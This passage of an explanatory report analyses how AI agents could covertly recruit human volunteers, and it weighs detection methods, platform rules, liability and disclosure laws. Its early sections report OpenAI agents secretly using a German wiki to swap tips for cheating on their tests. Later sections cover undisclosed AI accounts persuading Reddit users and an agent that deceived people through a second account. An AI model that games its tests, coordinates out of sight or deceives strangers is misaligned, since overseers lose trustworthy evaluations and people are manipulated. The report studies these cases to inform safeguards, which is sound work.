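In late August 2026, researchers searching the web for unauthorized AI agents found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, according to thinc.blog's *In Germany* (2026), which reposts a Reuters story. The agents were OpenAI's and had used the largely dormant site as a message board for about two months, swapping tips for cheating on tests that OpenAI had set them, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

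About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher, so the agents were hardly disguised. The wiki's moderators noticed and began deleting pages in June. Later the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site, which the researchers took as a sign that the company had found out and shut the agents down. The public heard nothing until Reuters published its story in September. The moderators had therefore noticed a problem months before anyone outside OpenAI explained it.

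Volunteers were looking for more sites within hours of the story. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German AI researcher, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases the agents had used. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a group on the chat service Discord. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that the group traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Nolan's follow-up article, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that one of these was a high school teacher's wiki about chemistry, which agents edited nearly 30 times from May to July. Researchers also found more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, where agents worked together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa.

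Most of the finds were only a handful of posts. When Axios published its article, nobody had independently confirmed much of the activity, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. The volunteers could read what the agents had written, but on most of the new sites they couldn't tell which company, if any, was running the agents.

An agent's statements about itself aren't conclusive either. In October, the volunteers described a large group of agents running on the cloud platform of Tencent, a Chinese company, and trying to answer questions about places in China. Some called themselves Claude, but Eicher, Elasky and colleagues think the agents were probably wrong (*We found a Chinese fleet*, 2026).

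The volunteers' success is encouraging because they started with one published case and needed no access to company records. But they were following names and phrases from that case, and a single agent with an ordinary username wouldn't have matched. The agents on the wiki were also writing for one another, so they had no reason to seem friendly or human, and thousands of edits to a nearly abandoned website are much stranger than a riddle on a history forum.

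### Four months on r/changemyview

AI accounts that pretended to be human lasted for months on a Reddit forum devoted to debate. On r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to change their minds and award a "delta" to anyone who succeeds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich ran 34 accounts there that posted AI-written comments without disclosing it. The Decoder reported that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examines a smaller archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, which the moderators released afterward.

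404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that one account claimed to be a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, and another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Some comments were tailored to a user's likely age, gender and politics, which another model had guessed from the user's earlier posts.

The forum bans undisclosed AI, and its members are practiced at finding flaws in what other people write. Even so, the experiment came to light because the researchers told the moderators about it on March 17, 2025, after they had finished, as part of a disclosure step in their approved plan. The moderators told the users on April 26. Their announcement, which the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces, lists 13 accounts that were still active. Reddit had already removed the others for breaking its terms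 of service, but nothing in the announcement suggests that Reddit had realized the accounts were connected.

A few users may have had private doubts that nobody recorded. The accounts also had an easier job than an AI organizing a mystery, which would have to answer the same curious people for days or weeks without contradicting itself. The 1,532 archived comments covered 1,515 threads, so an account rarely had to keep up a conversation, and the researchers read every comment before posting it.

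Jaidka and Ahmed did find a pattern, though, when they compared the comments with counterarguments that people had written on the same forum. The AI accounts were more adversarial, appealed to authority more often and relied more on outside sources than on experience. In about two-thirds of their comments, they claimed an identity or mentioned someone else's. Someone who read a thousand of these comments might have become suspicious, but most users would have seen only one or two, mixed in with everyone else's.

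### Who can recognize AI writing?

Most people can't reliably tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of this from 2025 and 2026 and found that participants mostly did little better than guessing. In one of the studies, people who knew that their chat partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who hadn't been told. The study had only 21 participants, but the gap is plausible, since people seldom check for something they don't expect.

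An honest-looking riddle may be harder to recognize as AI-written than a lie. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports an experiment with older models, such as GPT-4o. Participants recognized 58.6% of AI-written fake content as AI but only 44.6% of AI-written truthful content, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. The sundial agent's riddle is about real sundials and contains no false claims, apart from whatever it implies about its author.

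Practice makes people much better at spotting AI text. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes a study in which five people who often used AI for writing judged whether 300 articles were AI-written, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. A puzzle forum could easily have five members like that, but they would still have to think to question the riddle.

Software has become very good at the same task. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon recognized 97% of entirely AI-written texts and wrongly flagged just one of 9,687 that people had written. The texts averaged about 750 words, however, and a riddle might have forty. Rewriting can also defeat some detectors. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues found in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) that two detectors flagged fewer than 4% of AI-written abstracts after a commercial program had reworded them.

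Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show whether the organizer was an AI, because plenty of people now use AI to write. A retired teacher who sets a sundial quiz for the forum might ask a chatbot to make it rhyme, and the detector would correctly flag the verse even though a person organized the quiz.

### Why an odd request can seem normal

Even if everyone on the history forum knew that the riddle came from an AI, they wouldn't know what the photographs were for. Each volunteer has visited a churchyard and photographed a sundial, which is a pleasant and ordinary thing to do. Because the task is decomposed into steps like this, an honest participant has nothing to report.

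Puzzle players pool what they find, which should weaken that protection. If forum members put all fourteen photographs together, they could see that somebody was making a complete record of the city's sundials. But that record would be equally useful for a guidebook, a university thesis or an antique dealer's sales list. Its purpose depends on what the organizer does with the photographs afterward, and the volunteers have no part in that.

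A larger crowd gives an organizer more people to fool. If each participant independently had a 2% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that at least one would do so is about 45% in a crowd of 30 and nearly 100% in a crowd of 300. If splitting up the work cut each person's chance to 0.1%, those figures would fall to about 3% and 26%. The 2% and 0.1% are invented, and real participants aren't independent, because they reassure one another. An organizer could also reassure them, as the Mythos 5 agent did when its second account contradicted Demir. CASA, a cybersecurity research center at Ruhr University Bochum, describes a *Science* article about "malicious AI swarms", groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and vary their tone to look like separate people.

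Recruitment would be harder to notice in an alternate reality game (ARG) because secrecy is part of the fun. On most forums, a stranger who won't give a name, speaks in hints and wants people to be at a particular place at a particular time would worry somebody, but ARG players expect this from the puppet masters who run the game. If a player asks who is really running it, others may say that the question spoils the game or treat it as a new puzzle.

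The organizer might not need to hide that it is an AI. In *I Love Bees*, players were asked to help a damaged AI repair itself, and they correctly took this as a story. If a real AI agent made the same request to ARG players, many would probably assume that it was fiction too.

Players won't go along with everything, though. The ones who broke into a Microsoft executive's fake email account stopped when they thought it might be real. Secrecy makes a request seem normal only while people can believe that nobody outside the game will be hurt, so it wouldn't normalize plans that require visibly dangerous acts.

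### When most alarms are false

Anyone looking for hidden AI organizers would also have to deal with the huge number of mysteries that have none. As an illustration, a platform might have a million online mysteries, of which 1 in 10,000 has a hidden AI organizer, and a test might catch 90% of these and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. Nobody knows the real figures.

Suppose a platform hosts a million mysteries, 100 of them run by hidden AI organizers. A test catches 90 of those but also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are right, or about one in 112. The test is good, but hidden AI organizers are so rare that its small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

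A second test can help a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the first test looks at writing style and the second at account behavior, such as whether an account replies within seconds at all hours. If the second test is as accurate as the first and the platform acts only when both tests raise an alarm, 81 real cases and about 100 false alarms remain, so about 45% of alarms are correct.

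| Rule for raising an alarm | Real cases caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test flags the mystery | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two independent tests both flag it | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Three independent tests all flag it | 73 | 1 | 99% |
| Two tests flag it, but the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the tests being independent. Two programs that both judge writing style would tend to flag the same innocent people, so the second would add little. Each extra test also causes more real cases to be missed.

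On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, four accounts wrote almost a third of 405,707 comments. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) concludes that one person controlled all four, partly because they commented in rapid succession as they worked through the same posts. Anyone who had compared only the writing would have missed the connection, because each account's wording was more varied than usual.

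AI detectors are much less useful for finding hidden AI organizers if human puzzle setters also write with AI. The detectors that Desai and colleagues tested have a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%. With that rate and 97% of AI texts caught, about half the alarms in the imaginary million would lead to a hidden AI organizer if no human setters used AI. If 20% of them did, the detector would also correctly identify about 194,000 AI-written puzzles whose organizers are people, and only about one alarm in 2,000 would lead to a hidden AI organizer.

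How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens after a mystery is flagged. A history forum with 50 mysteries a year would get a false alarm from the original 1% test about once every two years, and its moderator could ask the person who posted the riddle a few questions. At the assumed rate, the same forum would see a real case about once every 200 years. A platform with a million mysteries would have about 10,000 false alarms, too many for moderators to follow up this way. If it removed every mystery it flagged, it would shut down 111 innocent games for each one that an AI was secretly running.

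## Which safeguards could prevent it?

A filter for dangerous requests wouldn't stop the sundial riddle, because photographing sundials isn't dangerous. Safeguards against hidden recruitment have to target something other than danger, such as the agent's honesty, its access to strangers or the kinds of tasks it gives them.

### What developers can do

A developer can train an agent to be honest with everyone it deals with, including people who aren't its users. The sundial agent would then tell the forum that it is an AI and wants photographs for a guidebook. It might lose few volunteers by being honest, since Foldit and Borderlands Science both attracted plenty of players without hiding what the work was for.

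But an honest agent can pass on only the information it has, and if the user has lied to it about the guidebook, it will unknowingly repeat the lie. Training is also unreliable. Mythos 5 tended to persuade itself that the person it was deceiving wasn't real.

Developers can test for this behavior before release, but ordinary manipulation tests could miss it. These tests usually measure whether a model can change the mind of the person it's talking to, and the sundial riddle doesn't change anyone's mind. A better test would give the agent a job it can't finish alone and a simulated forum of helpful people, then check what it tells them. The results would be hard to interpret if the agent detected that the forum was fake.

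Companies have disagreed about how much manipulation matters. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. Five months later, Google DeepMind added to its framework a harmful manipulation category, which covers models that could greatly change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more relevant to recruitment because it includes deception that distorts the behavior of large numbers of people. A company could follow any of these policies without testing whether its agents recruit volunteers under false pretenses.

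A developer or user can also require a person to approve what an agent does. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, doubts that this can work for every action, because agents make hundreds of decisions and reviewing them all would make the technology very slow. Reviewing only the critical decisions is difficult too, because it is hard to tell which ones are critical. Even an ordinary email might give away a company's secrets. Reviewers also tend to trust the system too much.

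First contact with strangers is easier to identify, and AI Digest already requires staff approval for it in the AI Village. The sundial agent would need approval once, for its first forum post, but the reviewer would see a charming riddle and probably approve it unless the agent also had to state what it would do with the photographs. The rule would take much more staff time for an agent that emails hundreds of hotels or suppliers.

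Developers can also monitor agents after release. But people who run an open-weight model themselves can avoid both approval rules and monitoring, and they can retrain the model to be less honest.

### Seven rules for screening tasks

Platforms can screen what agents post. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple rules on the 303 tasks they had collected from RentAHuman, where agents can hire people. The rules flagged 52 tasks, 51 of which the researchers had already labeled as abuse.

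The table lists the paper's count of tasks that broke each rule, along with a guess at how the rule would apply to *I Love Bees*. Some tasks broke more than one rule, so the counts add up to more than 52.

| What the rule looks for | Tasks flagged | Would it flag *I Love Bees*? |
|---|---|---|
| Many places at low pay | 35 | Yes, since it had thousands of players and didn't pay them |
| Payment or contact outside the site | 18 | Yes, since players got emails and phone calls |
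| Requests to create accounts | 8 | No |
| Mass following on social media | 5 | No |
| Shared login details | 4 | No |
| Secrecy or impersonation | 2 | Possibly, since actors played its characters |
| Requests for login codes | 1 | No |

The most productive rule would be useless for screening volunteer projects. Almost every community project invites many people to work unpaid, so the rule would flag every bird count and litter pick along with the sundial riddle. The other six rules would miss the riddle. A keyword rule works when the abuse is visible in the request, such as an offer of $12 for a new email account. But a puzzle can leave out the useful part of the task, as *I Love Bees* did when it gave players 210 coordinates and no instructions.

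The test probably also overstates how well the rules work, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after labeling the tasks and then tried them on those same tasks. They expect that a careful poster could get around the rules by rewording or splitting up requests. The six types of abuse they describe add up to only 35 tasks, and it is unclear what the other 16 were.

Some of the 51 may not have been abuse. The researchers classed the request for glacier photographs and the calls to a public library as reconnaissance, but a climate researcher might want the photographs, and someone compiling a directory might want the library's hours. The sundial agent's request could have been classed the same way, because even people who read a task carefully have to guess its purpose.

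Labeling the customer would be easier. RentAHuman's servers already give accounts different kinds of ID depending on whether they connect through the website or through software, so the site could have labeled all 99 programmatic tasks for workers. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend making such labels mandatory and adding warnings to risky types of task. But an agent that used the website would still look like a person.

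### Proving who is an agent and who is a person

An agent ID would follow an agent from one platform to another, like a car's number plate. In one proposal that Krook describes, every action an agent takes would be traceable to a person with a unique ID. All of that person's agents would belong to an "Algorithmic Corporation", which could sign contracts, hold money and pay fines.

Krook's main objection is that a user whose agent loses its ID could start another agent with a new one. Tying the ID to a person solves this only if the person can't easily get a second identity. An ID scheme also depends on agents presenting their IDs, and the sundial agent could open a forum account in the usual way without mentioning its ID.

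With proof of personhood, a website would ask people to show that they are human. An issuer would check that someone is a real person who hasn't already received a credential, then give them one. They could use it on the website, ideally without revealing their name.

A credential that limits each person to one account on a forum would be most useful against sock puppets, because an agent would struggle to invent a second member to vouch for the first. It wouldn't prove that a person wrote any particular post, though, since a user could lend the agent a credential or paste in text the agent wrote.

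The privacy objections are serious. Cryptography can stop a website from learning who someone is, but the issuer still has to examine that person's documents or body. In March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises for this purpose, to stop collecting such data there. A strict system could also exclude people without identity documents and deter those who need anonymity, such as whistleblowers. A history forum would probably lose more members by asking for credentials than it would to hidden agents.

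### When the planner can't be prosecuted

The long-standing criminal law doctrine of innocent agency treats someone who uses an unknowing person to commit a crime as the principal offender. In an old English case that Krook recounts, a man named Saunders poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife. She ate some and passed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder. It didn't convict his wife, because she knew nothing about the poison.

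An unwitting participant would usually have the same protection as Saunders's wife. Krook warns that someone who suspects a crime but takes a "don't ask questions" approach may lose that protection, because a court can treat willful ignorance as a guilty state of mind. This could apply to a player who stops believing that a game is only a game but keeps playing.

The doctrine places responsibility on whoever did the planning, which leaves a gap if the planner is an AI. Suppose the sundial agent tells the forum that an owner wants a broken dial removed for repair, although it has never spoken to the owner. A volunteer unscrews the dial and takes it home. The volunteer honestly believes the owner agreed, so the volunteer hasn't committed theft. A person who told that lie to get the dial could be guilty of theft through an innocent agent. But the user asked only for a guidebook and didn't know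 about the lie, and the AI can't be prosecuted.

In Krook's example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent starts an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to register the company and hold its meetings. In Krook's view, the user and the developer would escape liability because neither intended or foresaw the crime. The workers would be liable only if they knew about the crime.

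Krook works through five such scenarios and asks in each whether the user, the AI, the developer and the hired workers would be liable, which gives 20 outcomes. Somebody is clearly liable in only one, where a user deliberately has an agent commit a crime. Ten depend on what someone knew or intended or on whether they were negligent, and in nine there is no liability. Those nine overstate the gap, because five of them are for the AI itself, which is never liable, and a crime goes unpunished only if nobody involved is liable.

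To close the gap, Krook proposes several changes:

- Users and hired workers would face strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent or negligence, for risks that are common knowledge.
- Knowingly bypassing an AI's safety guardrails would be a crime.
- Courts could infer a developer's state of mind from its policies and systems, as Australian courts can with companies.
- Developers would face strict liability for risks to society as a whole.

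Krook rejects the idea of punishing AI agents, partly because a user could open a new chat and commit the same crime again.

Strict liability for workers would be unfair to volunteers, because it would blame someone who photographed a sundial for a plan they had no way of discovering. Krook also points out that if the user is anonymous, the workers may be the only people the police can identify, which gives the police a strong incentive to blame them. Liability for developers makes more sense because they can change how the agent behaves, but it would do little about an open-weight model that someone else had altered.

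### What an AI has to disclose

The broadest disclosure rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires whoever puts an AI system on the market to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

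In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted amendments to the Act known as the Digital Omnibus. Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mostly postponed deadlines. However, they didn't postpone the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The only grace period in Article 50 gave older systems until December 2 to start marking their output in a machine-readable way.

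Conventus Law notes that the Act never uses the word "agent", but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) do cover agents. Under them, an agent must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. If its developer can't predict whether it will meet people, it should identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. It must also disclose that it is an AI if asked. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

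The sundial agent would therefore have to tell a forum in the EU that it was an AI and name its user, but it wouldn't have to explain what the photographs were for. If the user posted the riddle by hand, the AI's role would probably no longer have to be disclosed, because the AI wouldn't be dealing with the forum directly. The Act has also banned harmful manipulation and deception by AI since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, but a harmless errand wouldn't break that ban.

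American laws are narrower. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) finds that state chatbot rules cover one-to-one conversations, mostly in commercial settings. The law firm Wiley's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* describes newer laws on companion chatbots, which are built to keep up a relationship with the user.

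| Law | When must someone disclose the AI? | In force from | Does it cover the sundial riddle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, Article 50** | When the AI deals directly with people and this isn't obvious | August 2026 | Yes, if the agent posts it in the EU |
| **California's bot law** | When someone uses a bot to mislead people in order to sell something or influence a vote | 2019 | No |
| **Maine** | When a bot used in trade could make a consumer think it is human | September 2025 | No |
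| **Utah** | When a consumer asks, or at the start of some sensitive professional services | May 2025, as amended | No |
| **New York, on companions** | At the start, then every three hours | November 2025 | Probably not |
| **Connecticut, on companions** | At the start, then every three hours, or hourly for minors | October 2026 | Probably not |
| **Washington, on companions** | At the start, then every three hours, or hourly for minors | January 2027 | Probably not |

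Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, an AI organizer could pose as a retired teacher for months, as long as it wasn't trying to sell something or influence an election. A bill to amend the law, *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

The companion laws might unintentionally cover some mysteries. Washington's definition includes systems that talk much like a person and can either sustain a relationship over several conversations or stir the user's emotions. An AI character in an alternate reality game might do both. A reminder every three hours that the character is an AI would annoy players but protect anyone who had mistaken it for a person.

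Eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, according to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws*. More rules may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* counts nearly 100 bills introduced that year. But Congress could undo much of this. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws.

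### Questions outside the game

Communities can act without waiting for any of this. A forum could adopt three rules for anyone who wants its members to do something in the real world.

**Forums could require each project to name a person responsible for it.** An AI can invent a name, so moderators would need to check it through a contact they found themselves, such as the switchboard of the library supposedly involved. This stops a casual deception but not a human user who vouches for the agent. Checking also takes moderators time, though a small forum with 50 mysteries a year would need only about one check a week.

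**Players need a way to ask questions outside the game**, so that "Is this real?" gets an answer that isn't part of the story. The Go Game's players had no such channel when they mistook a hotel employee for an actor and ignored his refusal. An agreed phrase that always meant "I'm not playing" might have settled it immediately. The organizer can still lie, but a direct lie is harder to excuse than a mysterious silence, and a later contradiction would expose it.

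Members could agree to refuse any task that involves trespassing, following a private person, photographing security arrangements or keeping secrets from the moderators. Such a rule would have prohibited the photographs of air defenses in Kharkiv. It works even when nobody can discover the organizer or the purpose, because members only have to look at the task itself.

A stop rule can't catch a harmful plan made entirely of harmless errands, but it would force an organizer to find someone else for any risky steps, and a paid worker leaves more records than a volunteer. Communities already enforce rules like this without outside help. The Cloudmakers' moderators shut down a suggestion that players try to solve the September 11 attacks, and they didn't have to prove that whoever made it had bad intentions.

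### Seventeen thousand tips

Ukraine has tried to warn likely recruits about Russian recruiters. Almost a quarter of the 800 people accused of sabotage and terrorism there in 2025 were under 18, Hon reports in *What's behind the rise of teens spying for Russia?*. The security service has run hundreds of high school classes on how the recruiters work, and has made sure teenagers know how long they could spend in prison. It also set up a Telegram chatbot called "Burn the FSB agent", where people can anonymously report an approach. The chatbot received 17,000 tips in 15 months.

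This shows that people will use a tip line, but not how many tips were useful or whether recruitment fell. Europol's appeals to identify objects also drew thousands of tips, but few helped investigators. Hon calls Ukraine's measures sensible but thinks it is too early to know whether they are working. Even a drop in arrests would be hard to interpret, because Russian handlers might have recruited fewer teenagers or just hidden them better. If some schools got the classes months before others, researchers could compare how students in the two groups responded to a fake recruitment attempt, although staging one during a war would raise other problems.

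The classes also teach students to spot recruiters who typically offer money and move from small favors to serious crimes. An AI that asked only for one photograph wouldn't fit that pattern. But a tip line could still help someone who had become more involved than they wanted, especially if a recruiter was using threats to stop them leaving.

Ukraine is also considering a social media ban for teenagers. Hon doubts it would work, because most teenagers have found ways around such bans and some apps are exempt. Australia's ban, for example, doesn't cover Discord, one of the places recruiters look for teenagers.

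### What legitimate games would lose

A strict rule that organizers must be named would have made *The Beast* impossible, since its makers refused to admit that there was a game. They could still have told a forum's moderators about it in confidence, which would have kept the secret from the players and given the moderators the power to stop the game. An anonymous artist could do the same, but would have to trust the moderators. Some would rather not publish than take that risk.

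The EU's rules already let makers of obviously artistic or fictional works disclose deepfakes in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. They also don't require disclosure of AI characters in a single-player video game if everyone can tell the characters are AI. An alternate reality game that mixed human actors with AI characters probably wouldn't qualify for that exemption, because a player who answered a payphone couldn't tell whether the caller was a person or an AI.

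Having to be honest would harm citizen science less, but paperwork could discourage small projects. A university can easily name a project leader, while three retired people counting newts in a local pond may not bother if they have to register first. Rules could avoid most of this damage by applying only when a stranger asks people to go somewhere, contact someone or collect information about other people. Desk-based puzzles would be exempt, and so would the newt count, because its organizers already know one another.

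Driving games away could even make recruitment easier. Hon describes two teenagers in Rotterdam who reportedly scanned about a thousand Wi-Fi networks, including some at Europol's headquarters, after Russian hackers offered them a few hundred dollars. One of them had a supermarket job, played field hockey and came from a stable home, and some people speculated that he wanted excitement. Hon argues that teenagers need safer activities that still feel a little secret and dangerous, which could include alternate reality games.
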